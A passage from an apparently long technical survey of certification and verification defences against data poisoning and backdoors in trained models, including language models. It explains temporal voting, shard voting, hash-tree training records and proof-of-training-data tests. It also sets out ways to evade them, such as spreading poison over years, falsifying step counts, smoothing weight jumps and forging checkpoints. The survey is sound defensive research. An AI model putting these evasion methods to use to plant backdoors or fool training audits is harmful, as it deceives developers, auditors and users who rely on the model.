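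With the three best combinations, eight attackers who could see all the honest updates got the backdoor to work on 14% to 36% of triggered pictures. A defence counted as successful if the backdoor worked less than half the time. Accuracy on normal pictures was 75% to 80%, compared with about 85% without any defence. The server also needs access to the individual updates and clean data of its own, which was 2,000 images in these tests.

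Attackers have improved their triggers too. One attack, IBA, adjusts its trigger to the model. Dao and colleagues tested seven robust or size-limiting rules against it on CIFAR-10, assuming that 10% of participants were compromised. The attack succeeded 100% of the time under six of the rules and 61% of the time under the seventh. But the trigger already fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning, so checking updates could not have stopped the attack completely.

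Attackers can also split the trigger into pieces and use one piece each. Researchers had reported that this makes backdoors stronger and harder to detect, but they had compared several attackers using pieces with a single attacker using the whole trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, separated the effect of splitting the trigger from the effect of adding attackers in 875 training runs. Adding attackers raised success by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the set-up. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers changed success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points, and helped mainly when the pieces were in the corners of the image. In one setting, a single attacker who struck four times did almost as well as four attackers. Models trained on pieces also responded to a single piece nearly as well as to the whole trigger, so a defender who tests only the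 whole trigger can miss working backdoors.

A federated model can also pick up a backdoor when every participant is honest. *ProtegoFed* (2026) studies the fine-tuning of language models by participants who have unknowingly collected some poisoned examples. The shared model began to show the backdoor when about 2% of the examples were poisoned, and showed it strongly at around 10%. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that Zhao and colleagues (2026) found success rates above 85% with less than 10% poisoned data, and that existing federated defences failed because they are designed to detect malicious participants. In this case the participants sign genuine updates that they computed exactly as the server asked.

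## Dated training examples and robustness certificates

Most proofs about poisoning assume a limit on how many examples the attacker can corrupt. That assumption is weak on the open web, where an attacker can nearly always post more. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, instead assume a limit on when the attacker can act. They date every training example and prove that an attack confined to a short period cannot change certain predictions, even if the attacker posts a million examples in that period.

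### Earliness and duration

An example's date, which they call its birth date, is when it became available for collection. A company might use the time at which a customer created a record. A developer who scrapes websites might use the upload date on the page, or the day the crawler first saw it. Two measures then describe an attack:

earliness = t_end − t_first + 1

duration = t_last − t_first + 1

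Here t_first and t_last are the dates of the earliest and latest poisoned examples, and t_end is the date when data collection ends. Examples that the attacker removes also count as poisoned. If collection ends in December and the attacker posts poisoned examples from March to May, the earliness is ten months and the duration is three months. A burst of edits timed for one Wikipedia snapshot has a duration of one month, regardless of how many articles it changes.

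Their defence, temporal aggregation, suits developers who retrain regularly:

1. At the end of each month, the developer trains a new model on the data from the last n months only.
2. The developer keeps the k most recent models.
3. Each of these models votes on every input, and the answer with the most votes wins. A fixed rule settles ties.

Suppose n is 1 and seven models, one for each month from January to July, vote on the topic of a headline. Six choose "politics" and one chooses "travel". Poison from two months can reach only two models, so at worst it turns 6–1 into 4–3, and "politics" still wins. Poison from three months could turn it into 3–4. The prediction is therefore certified for attacks that last up to two months.

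Overlapping training periods weaken the certificate. If each model trains on three months of data, poison from April and May reaches the models made in April, May, June and July, and the vote could become 2–5. In general, if each model trains on n months of data, an attack lasting τ months reaches up to τ + n − 1 models. Overlap does no harm if the attack begins just before data collection ends, because the later models that would have trained on the poison do not exist yet.

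The proof holds even if some of the training data is already poisoned. Suppose two of the seven models had trained on poisoned data when they produced the 6–1 vote. Removing the poison could change at most two votes, so "politics" would still have won. The developer therefore knows that no attack of two months or less decided this answer, even without knowing whether an attack took place.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, sorted into 41 categories. A single model trained on the latest month correctly categorized 54% of later headlines. With 24 monthly models, they certified a sizable share of headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months before the end of collection, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Eleven months is about the limit for 24 models, because a twelve-month attack would control half the votes.

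But older voters can be out of date. Training one model on the last twelve months instead of the last month lowered its accuracy on world news from 59% to 26%, although accuracy on travel rose from 52% to 62%. All 24 voters also used the same pre-trained language model, RoBERTa, to turn headlines into numbers, with only a final layer trained separately for each. The proof does not cover poison in RoBERTa's training data, which would have reached all 24 at once.

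### Can timestamps prevent backdating?

The certificate is valid only if attackers cannot set the dates of their examples. If an attacker could spread July's poisoned examples across the whole year, they would reach all seven models in the example above.

Trusted timestamps suit this problem well, and one a month is enough. A developer can hash all the data collected in March and have the hash timestamped on 31 March. If an attacker adds a new example to the March data in July, the data will no longer match the timestamped hash, even if the attacker has broken into the developer's database and changed the dates.

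The timestamp has to cover the example itself, not just its address. In split-view poisoning, the address on the dataset's list is old, but the image at that address is new. A developer who dated images by the age of the list would give the poisoned images too early a date. Upload dates have a similar weakness. HuffPost's newsroom controls the dates on its headlines, but someone who buys an expired domain can put any date on its pages.

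The date a page was first crawled is safer, but it is of little use for old material. A developer who downloads ten years of web pages this month would have to date them all this month, so they would all go to the same voter. A developer who trusts an archive could use its capture dates instead.

Deletions can also break the assumption. Wang and Feizi assume that an attacker removes only examples dated within the attack. But this year, an attacker could take down a page dated 2023 before the developer downloads it. Developers who keep their own timestamped copies avoid this problem.

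Timestamps can't stop an attacker from spreading poisoned documents over a long period. In experiments, 250 such documents were enough to backdoor a 13-billion-parameter model. An attacker could post that many, one a week, over nearly five years, which would make the limit on duration useless. Models each trained on a single month of data might still resist, since each one's training data would include only four or five of the documents.

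### Limits on the number of corrupted examples

Voting also works without dates. A developer can split the training data into separate parts, known as shards, and train one model on each, so that a corrupted example reaches only one model. If the winning answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, then k corrupted examples cannot change the result as long as

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

The factor of 2 is there because each captured model takes a vote from the winner and gives one to the runner-up.

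*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends this method to language models. Generation is harder to certify than classification because changing one word affects every word after it. The paper also distinguishes two guarantees. An answer is stable if poison cannot change it at all, and valid if poison cannot turn it into a particular harmful answer. The second guarantee is often all a developer needs.

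In their largest test, they divided 50,000 examples of software agents choosing tools into 500 shards and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-weight model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. This is almost the maximum possible when 500 models vote. A wrong choice can be certified as firmly as a right one, and the agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. Training took under two hours on one GPU, but running the 500 models one after another raised the time per answer from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require much more hardware.

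Longer answers were much harder to protect. With 20 shards and models of one to four billion weights, plain voting guaranteed only about the first six tokens of an answer against a single corrupted example, and less than one token on average against nine.

Voting can help even where the proof no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a dataset of human preferences to plant chosen names in a model's answers. They poisoned far more than the nine examples that 20 voters can be certified against. In one case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the 20 voters.

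All of this concerns fine-tuning. The 500 models started from the same pretrained weights, so a backdoor learned in pretraining could be in all of them. To certify pretraining against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 separately pretrained models that all agreed. Splitting the 260 billion tokens of the 13-billion-weight model among them would give each about 520 million tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model of only 26 million weights.

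The formula is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one corrupted example can capture a whole model. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many flipped labels each model can withstand, and then find the fewest flips an attacker needs to overturn the vote. On CIFAR-10, ten shards analysed this way withstood up to 26.5% more flipped labels in the median case than 1,000 shards under the old assumption. Using fewer shards also means more data for each model and fewer models to train. But the result covers only changes to labels, and only for infinitely wide networks, an idealisation that is easier to analyse than a real network.

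### Following every possible training run

A developer who wants to keep a single model needs a proof that covers every model the attacker could have produced. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) constructs such a proof by replacing each weight with a range. Suppose a weight starts at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the permitted poison could put the gradient anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3. After one step, the weight is between 0.47 and 0.49. The next step starts from that range and usually widens it. If every network within the final ranges gives the same answer to an input, no permitted poison could have changed that answer.

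*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) applies similar bounds to examples that an attacker adds or removes. Such proofs never certify anything false, but their ranges of weights include many combinations that no real attack could reach, and the ranges can soon become too wide to guarantee anything.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid this looseness by writing all of training as one optimisation problem. Each training example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker corrupts the example and 0 if not, and the sum of these variables may not exceed the attacker's budget. Further equations describe every training step and the final test. A solver then searches for the most damaging attack while lowering a proven upper bound on the damage that any attack could do. When the damage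 from the worst attack found equals the bound, the developer knows the exact worst case. If time runs out first, the bound is still a valid certificate.

The exact method takes a great deal of computation, and it was tested on models with a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training examples. On an artificial dataset of 100 points, with an hour for each problem, the solver could prove the exact worst case only for up to five flipped labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. Each proof also holds only for one set of starting weights and one order of the data. The method is best seen as a way to measure how loose the faster methods are. On the same problems, those methods could not guarantee any accuracy above zero.

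### Barrier certificates

Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, handle larger networks with a tool from control engineering. They treat training as a path through the space of possible weights, and call weights unsafe if they lower accuracy on a test set by more than a chosen amount. A barrier certificate is a function B of the weights θ that meets three conditions:

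- B(θ) ≤ 0 for all starting weights.
- B(θ) > 0 for all unsafe weights.
- If B(θ) ≤ 0, it is still ≤ 0 after another training step on any permitted poison.

Training that meets these conditions can never reach unsafe weights. Nobody can write down such a function for a real network, so Taheri and colleagues train a second network to act as B. They train B on the results of 1,500 to 5,000 training runs with different amounts of poison, then check it on 200 to 2,500 new runs.

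The largest networks had about 11 million weights. For one of them, trained on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the images altered, the certificate puts accuracy at 70% or more as long as the change to each image, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes, is at most 0.52. Each certificate took between 13 and 138 minutes. One took 72 minutes for 5,000 training runs on four GPUs, or less than a second per run, so either the training was very short or the reported times leave some of it out. Thousands of runs are impractical for a large language model, which a developer may be able to afford to train only once.

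The guarantee is weaker than the word "certificate" suggests. If B passes N randomly chosen runs, then with confidence 1 − β the chance ε that another random run breaks the conditions satisfies

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β

With 600 runs and 99.99% confidence, ε is about 1.5%. But an attacker doesn't pick poison at random, and may look for the cases in that 1.5%. The method also covers only changes to images, so it does not apply to label flipping.

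A backdoor could also escape the certificate because the certificate limits the loss of accuracy on ordinary test images, and a good backdoor causes almost none. Taheri and colleagues also certify robustness to changes in test images, but separately from changes in the training data, and a backdoor attack needs both.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) presents a certificate guaranteeing that a prediction stays the same if at most R training examples change and the input also moves by at most a distance ρ. The guarantee does not cover triggers that change the input by more than ρ. The method adds random noise during training and to the input, then takes the most likely answer over this noise. With enough noise, similar datasets lead to similar spreads of answers. Differential privacy, a theory developed to hide individual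 people's data, limits how much these spreads can differ. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

A developer who uses voting can also count the votes for each input as it arrives, including any trigger it contains. If the margin is large enough, the permitted amount of poison cannot have changed the answer to that input. But this gives no assurance about triggers that nobody has sent yet.

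### Protection without detection

Suppose a developer splits the training data into 500 shards, trains a model on each, and then hashes and timestamps all the models. If 20 shards contain a poisoned example, the timestamp check still passes because the poisoning happened before the models were hashed. But if the models vote 400 to 100 on an input, the 20 models trained on those shards cannot have decided the answer, so the undetected poison did no harm to this prediction.

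Suppose the attacker had reached 400 shards. The attacker's answer could win by 400 to 100, and the formula would certify it against 149 further corrupted examples. The developer would see the same vote and certificate as before. The developer could tell the two cases apart only by assuming a limit on the amount of poison, and the certificate provides no evidence for that limit.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make this objection about attacks on inputs in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, where they write that a certificate "provides no information for distinguishing between clean and attacked samples". They point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer would earn a certificate for every input. Such a classifier would also be immune to poisoning, even though it is useless. They also warn that certificates can guide attackers by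 showing where an attack could succeed. With voting, an attacker could use a published margin to work out roughly how many examples to corrupt.

They answer the argument that some protection is better than none by warning that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other defences. That is a good reason to state the limit next to every certificate, but not to give up on the proofs. A developer with good reason to believe that an attacker corrupted fewer than 150 examples learns something useful from a vote of 400 to 100.

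Such grounds are hard to find for web data. An attacker could have controlled about 40,000 images in LAION-400M for sixty dollars a year. Certifying even a unanimous answer against that many images would take more than 80,000 models.

The proof holds only if each model trained solely on its own shard. If a careless developer trained all 500 models on the complete dataset, a single poisoned example could influence every vote, but the files would look the same to a buyer and their signatures would still be valid.

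## A signed hash tree of the training run

A buyer could detect that mistake with a certificate that covers the training run as well as the finished files, such as the signed training record that Berghoff proposed in 2020. The record may fill terabytes, but the developer signs only one short hash, the root of a hash tree.

### Hash trees

Take four documents, A, B, C and D. As in Sentry's tree of weight blocks, the developer hashes each one and then combines the hashes in pairs:

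h_AB = H(H(A) | H(B))

h_CD = H(H(C) | H(D))

root = H(h_AB | h_CD)

The bar means writing one string after the other. A change to any document changes the root. To prove that C is in the tree, the developer provides C and two hashes, H(D) and h_AB. The verifier hashes C, combines the result with H(D) to get h_CD, combines that with h_AB, and compares the result with the signed root. Nobody can do this for a document outside the tree without finding two inputs with the same hash.

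The verifier does not need to see A, B or D. Doubling the number of documents adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a tree of a million documents has 20 hashes.

### What goes into the tree

Berghoff's tree contains everything that someone would need to repeat the training exactly:

- the network's architecture and starting weights
- the training procedure, including the loss function, the learning rate and other settings, and the random seeds
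- a numbered list with the hash of every training example
- the order in which the training program used the examples
- checkpoints, if the verifier is to check only part of the run, each with its step number and whatever else the next step depends on, such as the state of the random number generator

The examples themselves stay with the developer. Each hash has to cover the label too, as in Dahme's tree for the vehicle recordings.

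Checkpoints take up most of the space. Berghoff allows 1 gigabyte for each checkpoint of a network with about 134 million weights, so 2,500 of them would need 2.5 terabytes. For the 13-billion-weight model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, the weights alone would take up about 130 terabytes across 2,500 checkpoints at the same precision.

### Complete and partial checks

For a complete check, the verifier goes through four steps:

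1. Check the signature on the root.
2. Hash the record and confirm that the result is the root.
3. Hash the training data and compare the results with the list.
4. Train the network again from its starting weights and compare the outcome with the delivered model.

The last step costs as much as the original training, and on GPUs even an honest rerun may not give exactly the same weights.

The verifier can also check only part of the run. The checkpoints divide it into segments, and the verifier picks a few at random after the developer has signed the root. For each segment, the developer supplies the checkpoints at both ends, the data used in between, and the hashes that prove they belong to the tree. The verifier then repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next. Checking 50 of 2,500 segments takes 2% of the work of repeating the whole run, and the developer has to disclose only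 a small part of the data.

### How often a spot-check misses tampering

Suppose the run has m segments, the developer falsified a of them, and the verifier checks v. The first segment drawn is genuine with probability 1 − a/m. If it is, m − 1 segments remain, so the next is genuine with probability 1 − a/(m − 1), and so on. The chance that the tampering goes unnoticed is

p = (1 − a/m) × (1 − a/(m − 1)) × … × (1 − a/(m − v + 1))

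If v is much smaller than m, every factor is close to 1 − a/m. And because 1 − x is close to e^(−x) when x is small,

p ≈ (1 − a/m)^v ≈ exp(−av/m)

If 5 of 2,500 segments are falsified and 50 are checked, the shortcut and the exact product both give a 90% chance of missing all 5. If 500 are checked, the shortcut gives 37% and the exact product gives 33%. The shortcut's figure is higher because it treats the share of falsified segments as constant, but each genuine segment drawn raises that share among the rest.

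| Falsified segments (of 2,500) | 50 checked | 500 checked | 1,250 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% unnoticed | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 90% | 33% | 3% |
| 50 | 36% | 0.001% | practically 0% |

Berghoff notes that an attacker who falsifies very few segments can use only a little poison, which might make the attack fail. But dividing Pythia's run of about 142,000 batches into 2,500 segments puts about 57 batches in each. The four poisoned batches that made Pythia switch to German would fit into one segment. An attacker who edits the weights by hand between two training steps also falsifies only one segment. To have a 95% chance of catching a single falsified segment, the verifier would have to check 95% of the run.

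Spot-checks work much better against a developer who skips part of the training to save money. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested this on networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights by faking the last part of some runs and checking ten segments of each. When a tenth of the run was fake, at most 35% of the fakes should have passed in theory, and between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of network. When 30% was fake, only 2% to 4% passed. Checking 29 segments would catch 95% of the runs with a tenth faked, however long the run. But a single tampered segment, which could be enough to plant a backdoor, would be caught only 1.5% to 12% of the time.

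*Verde* (2025) replaces sampling with a second trainer who runs the same program. If the two results differ, a referee compares the hashes of their checkpoints to find the first that disagrees. The trainers then repeat the segment ending there with more closely spaced checkpoints, until the referee has narrowed the disagreement to a single step. This method can detect even one false step if the other trainer is honest, but it requires training the model twice.

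### Lying about the number of steps

Berghoff describes a stronger attack on partial checks, in which the developer lies about the number of training steps in a segment. Suppose the record lists 57 steps for every segment, but in one of them the developer ran those 57 and then 500 more on poisoned data. Only that segment is false, so a verifier who checks 50 of 2,500 segments will miss it 98% of the time, however many poisoned steps it contains.

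Five hundred extra steps would probably move the weights unusually far, so the verifier could favour segments with large changes in the weights or in performance. But the attacker can invent weights for the next few checkpoints to spread the large change over ten segments. Rerunning any of those ten would reveal a mismatch. But if they no longer stand out, the verifier must again choose segments at random, and 50 checks would miss all ten about 82% of the time.

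### Choosing segments on a blockchain

Navarro, Standing and colleagues, in *Ensuring Trustworthy Neural Network Training via Blockchain*, built a system that relies on such large changes. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep together, so that no single one can rewrite old entries. A submitter gives the network access to the training data and to snapshots from regular intervals of training. The software then measures how much the weights changed in each interval:

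Δw = |change in weight 1| + |change in weight 2| + … + |change in weight n|

The scheme flags the training intervals where the change in weights, Δw, is unusually large. Groups of computers on the network repeat the training for those intervals, compare the results with the snapshots and vote on whether to accept the model.

To test the selection rule, Navarro and colleagues put a backdoor pattern into the training data of some intervals. The rule flagged every poisoned interval, and 86% of the intervals it flagged were poisoned. A rule based on the straight-line distance between the old and new weights missed a third of the poisoned intervals. They also had some computers on the network report false results. With up to 20% of the computers doing this, the network still correctly accepted or rejected 85% of models. That test used only 20 models, half of them clean, so a network that accepted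 every model would have scored 50%.

When poison causes a visible jump, this method can find a single bad interval that a random check would almost certainly miss. But a submitter can run the same calculation beforehand, see which intervals stand out and smooth them over. The experiments did not test this attack. They also used small, simple networks, and the calculation began to slow noticeably as models approached 70,000 weights. Poison spread evenly over a whole run, like Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, would probably not make any interval stand out.

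The blockchain adds little to the security of the record, since a signed and timestamped root already makes later changes detectable. It mainly adds a group of verifiers who share the work of retraining and publish their verdicts. *OVIG* (2026), a newer design, puts only the hash-tree roots of the model and data on the blockchain and stores the large files elsewhere.

### The stated data, clean or not

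Navarro and colleagues write that their system detects whether a model has been poisoned, but it does so only if the verifiers retrain on clean data.

Berghoff is more careful, claiming only that a complete check shows the listed data produced the model. He thinks that searching all of that data for poison by hand is unrealistic in most cases, and that the automatic detectors of 2020 were too unreliable against sophisticated attacks.

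The spot-check by Nguyen and colleagues rejected every run in which the trainer had flipped labels, even when just 10% of the labels were wrong. This worked only because the verifier had the original labels to retrain on.

The starting weights raise the same problem if the developer began with another company's pretrained model, because the tree contains those weights but no record of how that company made them. A complete check would miss a backdoor in those weights unless the pretrained model came with its own record and someone had examined it.

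### Finding the affected models later

Once someone discovers a poisoned document, a developer with a tree for each of its models can find out which ones were trained on it by hashing the document and searching each model's list for that hash. If a model was trained on 260 million documents, proving to a customer that the poisoned one is on its list takes about 28 hashes, because 2²⁸ is about 268 million, plus a few more to connect the list to the rest of the tree. The 28 hashes take up less than a kilobyte.

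The developer must have signed the root before anyone knew about the poison. Otherwise the developer could write a new record that leaves out the poisoned document, and a partial check might not expose the omission.

Because the tree also includes the order of the data, it shows when the model was trained on the document. The developer could go back to the last checkpoint before the poison and retrain from there. If all the poison came in the last tenth of training, the developer would avoid repeating the first 90%. But if 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random, the first would on average come 0.4% of the way through the run, and the developer would have to repeat nearly all the training.

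The hash of one poisoned document does not help find the others. Each of the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study combined a different opening with different gibberish, so every hash was different, and finding the rest would take a text search for the trigger.

Other developers may also have built on an affected model. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traces such connections and finds many that are easy to overlook. For example, a classifier for selecting mathematical training text was trained on ratings from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. A model trained on the selected text depends indirectly on Llama, even though Llama appears nowhere in its dataset.

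In voluntary guidelines, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which Germany's federal office for information security helped to lead, asks developers to publish an inventory for each AI system. The inventory should include each model's hash, the model it was built from and any known models derived from it. This information would help to find who might be affected, but confirming that a certain document was in the training data still requires a record like Berghoff's.

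### Proving that a document is absent

Customers who use the developer's other models will want to know that those were not trained on the poisoned document. The examples in Berghoff's list are numbered but not sorted by hash, so a verifier has to search the whole list to confirm that the document is absent. The hashes of 260 million documents would take up about 8.3 gigabytes, which is manageable, but anyone who has the list can test whether any document they know is in the training data.

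Sorting the hashes allows a much shorter proof that a hash is missing. *Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves* (alinush, 2023) gives an example with the numbers 2, 3, 6, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 14 as leaves ("Merkle tree" is another name for a hash tree). To show that 8 is missing, the developer proves that 7 and 9 are in the tree and are next to each other, which leaves no room for 8. This takes at most about twice as many hashes as proving that a number is present.

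This works only if the developer sorts the leaves honestly. A dishonest developer could put 7 and 9 side by side and 8 somewhere else, then produce valid proofs both that 8 is present and that it is absent. To prevent this, the tree can store the smallest and largest leaf below each branching point, and the verifier can check that these ranges fit together.

Laurie and Kasper, in *Revocation Transparency*, instead give every possible hash its own place in the tree. With SHA-256 there are 2²⁵⁶ places, each containing a 1 if the item is present or a 0 if it is not. Nearly all the places are empty, and empty branches of the same size have the same hash, so a computer has to calculate hashes separately only for branches that contain an item. To prove that a document is absent, the developer shows that its place contains a 0. The document's hash determines that place, so the developer cannot hide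 it elsewhere. Dahlberg, Pulls and Peeters (2016), in *Efficient Sparse Merkle Trees*, produced such proofs in under four milliseconds.

All these proofs are about the list, and a developer can train on documents that are not on it. Only rerunning the training can expose that, so *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines such proofs with reruns. Its software records fingerprints of the data at every training step and repeats about 1% of the steps during training. A verifier can then check whether a text was used. The fingerprints cover short overlapping passages, so the search can also find part of a document, whereas a hash of the whole document would not match a copy with one changed comma.

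Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with up to 2 billion weights, and it slowed training of the largest by at most 19%. The fast version depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma have to assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate it.

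## Proof of training data from saved checkpoints

A year after Berghoff proposed signed training records, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a similar record for a different purpose in *Proof-of-Learning*. It would let the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it, and let a company that outsources training check the work. As in Berghoff's partial check, a verifier repeats some of the steps between saved checkpoints, but accepts them if the recomputed weights come within a fixed distance of the saved ones. To save computation, the verifier can repeat only the few largest updates in each pass through the data, on the theory that a forger would have to make large jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computation as honest training.

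Five months later Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged records with much less computation by altering training examples until they seemed to produce the checkpoints a forger wanted. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that this worked only if the forger could decide how far apart the checkpoints were. They then found forgeries that took almost no computation. In one, the forger draws a straight line from some starting weights to the stolen model, saves closely spaced points along it as checkpoints, and reports a learning rate near zero. When the verifier repeats a step, the weights barely move, so they end up close enough to the next checkpoint. This forgery passed even when the verifier repeated every step. In another, the forger runs a few real training steps with a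 high learning rate and invents the rest. The verifier checks only the largest updates, which are the real ones.

### What the developer has to prove

Proof-of-learning was aimed at forgers who want to avoid the cost of training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, consider a developer who did train the model, at full cost, but wants to hide some of the data, perhaps because a regulator has banned it. Suppose the developer trained on the dataset D* and got the weights W*. A protocol is a proof of training data if it meets two conditions:

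- If the developer declares D*, the verifier accepts with high probability.
- If the developer declares any other dataset, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever feasible method the developer used to fake the evidence.

The second condition is stricter than anything in proof-of-learning, because this forger may spend more on the fake than the training cost.

The developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the settings and the checkpoints. The transcript can mislead because the checkpoints may not come from training on the declared data, or because the developer may have found a second dataset that leads to the same weights. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes how the second case would let a developer show that a model both did and did not train on the same example.

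Choi and colleagues call their protocol a toolkit of heuristics and do not prove that it meets the definition. They also acknowledge that any check that uses much less computation than training will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few examples.

### Why a rerun does not match exactly

The most reliable test is still to repeat a segment of the training. But two runs with the same data and settings usually end with slightly different weights, because computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each 0.004 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, which brings the total to 1.01. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which it combines their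 results can depend on the chip, the software and the number of machines. The resulting differences in the weights carry into every later training step.

The verifier therefore needs a tolerance. Choi and colleagues accept a segment if

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½ (‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)] < ε

Here Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, Ŵᵢ is the verifier's own result, and ε is the tolerance. The denominator is the average distance the weights moved in the recorded segment and the verifier's rerun. Dividing by it defeats the straight-line forgery. When the verifier reruns a forged segment, the weights hardly move from Wᵢ₋₁, so the numerator is about ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ and the denominator is about half that. The ratio is about 2, however closely the forger spaces the checkpoints.

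Retraining a segment takes a lot of compute, so the protocol runs tests that need less compute on every segment and retrains only those that look suspicious, plus a few chosen at random.

### The memorization test

Models do slightly better on text they have just trained on than on similar text they have never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this for a text d and a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

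The held-out texts are similar ones that the developer kept out of training. M rises sharply at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, and then fades as training continues. The verifier samples about 1% of the texts that the developer lists for segment i and calculates the jump for each:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

If the developer invented the checkpoint or trained on something else, there is no unusual jump. To test this, the verifier finds the median jump for texts from the whole dataset and counts how many of the segment's texts exceed it. If the segment had nothing to do with the checkpoint, each text would have a 50% chance of exceeding the median. The chance of 70 or more out of 100 texts exceeding it would then be about one in 25,000.

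The jumps also limit how much of a segment the developer can have skipped. Take the value of Δ that 10% of the held-out texts fall below. Skipped texts behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below it too. If the developer skipped a share κ of the segment, at least 0.1κ of its texts must be below that value, and therefore

κ ≤ (share of the segment's texts below the value) / 0.1

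If only 0.5% of the segment's texts fall below the threshold, the developer skipped at most about 5% of them. The test works better on larger models. This upper limit was too loose to be much use for a version of Pythia with 70 million weights, but for one with a billion weights it was about 5% on honest training, even with 5,000 steps between checkpoints. Memorization is weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

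### A seed made from the data

None of this stops a developer from looking for a second dataset that leads to the same weights. The easiest way would be to present the finished model as the "random" starting weights. Another would be to design examples that push the weights towards W*. To prevent both, Choi and colleagues require the developer to calculate the random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

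The dᵢ are the training examples, H is a cryptographic hash function, and ∘ joins strings end to end. The developer chooses r, a 32-bit number, and can run the same data with different seeds by changing it. Public random-number generators turn s into the starting weights and the order of the examples, and the last examples in that order become the held-out set. Anyone with the hashes of the examples can repeat the calculation.

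To alter one example so that it pushes the weights in a certain direction, the developer needs to know what the weights will be when training reaches that example. But changing even one bit of the example changes the seed s, which changes the initial weights and the order of the data. The weights at that point will then be different too, so the developer can only guess and try again. Fixing the seed also prevents a developer from choosing "random" numbers that conceal a backdoor.

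The argument that nobody can efficiently find a second dataset is informal, and Choi and colleagues give a case where it fails. A model with a single linear layer ends up near the same weights from any starting point, so a forger can ignore the seed. Large networks can end up at many different weights, so the argument is plausible for them.

### Four kinds of fraud on GPT-2

Choi and colleagues tested the protocol on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, in its version with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on batches of 491,520 tokens, 8.8 billion tokens in all, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The new tests added 1.3% to the computing cost. For each segment, the verifier calculates four sets of losses, each on 1% as many texts as the segment contains, and calculating a loss takes about a third of the work of training on the same text:

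4 × 0.01 × ⅓ ≈ 0.013

The figure leaves out retraining. There are 18 segments, so repeating just one adds another 5.6%.

In the first fraud, called gluing, the developer reports the first nine checkpoints of one run followed by the later checkpoints of another, which hides the data used early in the second run. The weights jumped where the runs met, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the texts the developer had listed as training data before that point.

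A developer can smooth out the jump by inventing checkpoints between the two runs. In the test of this interpolation attack, the loss on held-out text looked normal throughout, but the invented checkpoints had not memorized the data listed for them. Sampling 1% of the data was enough to reveal this. The developer could briefly train each invented checkpoint on its listed data, but that would move the weights further, which might also be detectable.

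The third fraud left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data. The limit on κ separated even the 5% case from honest training. Because it is only an upper limit, it cannot prove that any data is missing, but the verifier can use it to choose which segment to repeat.

In the last test, the developer secretly added data to one segment, either 50% more web text or 5% code from GitHub. The memorization test found nothing, because the verifier can test only the texts that the developer has listed. Retraining the segment revealed the addition, because the verifier's weights ended up further from the saved checkpoint than those of honest reruns. The verifier therefore has to choose the right segment to retrain, which is easy if the developer added data throughout. In these tests, the extra data also made the weights move noticeably further than in neighbouring segments, but a developer could offset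 this by leaving out some of the listed data or briefly using a lower learning rate than the one in the transcript.

### Poison smaller than one batch

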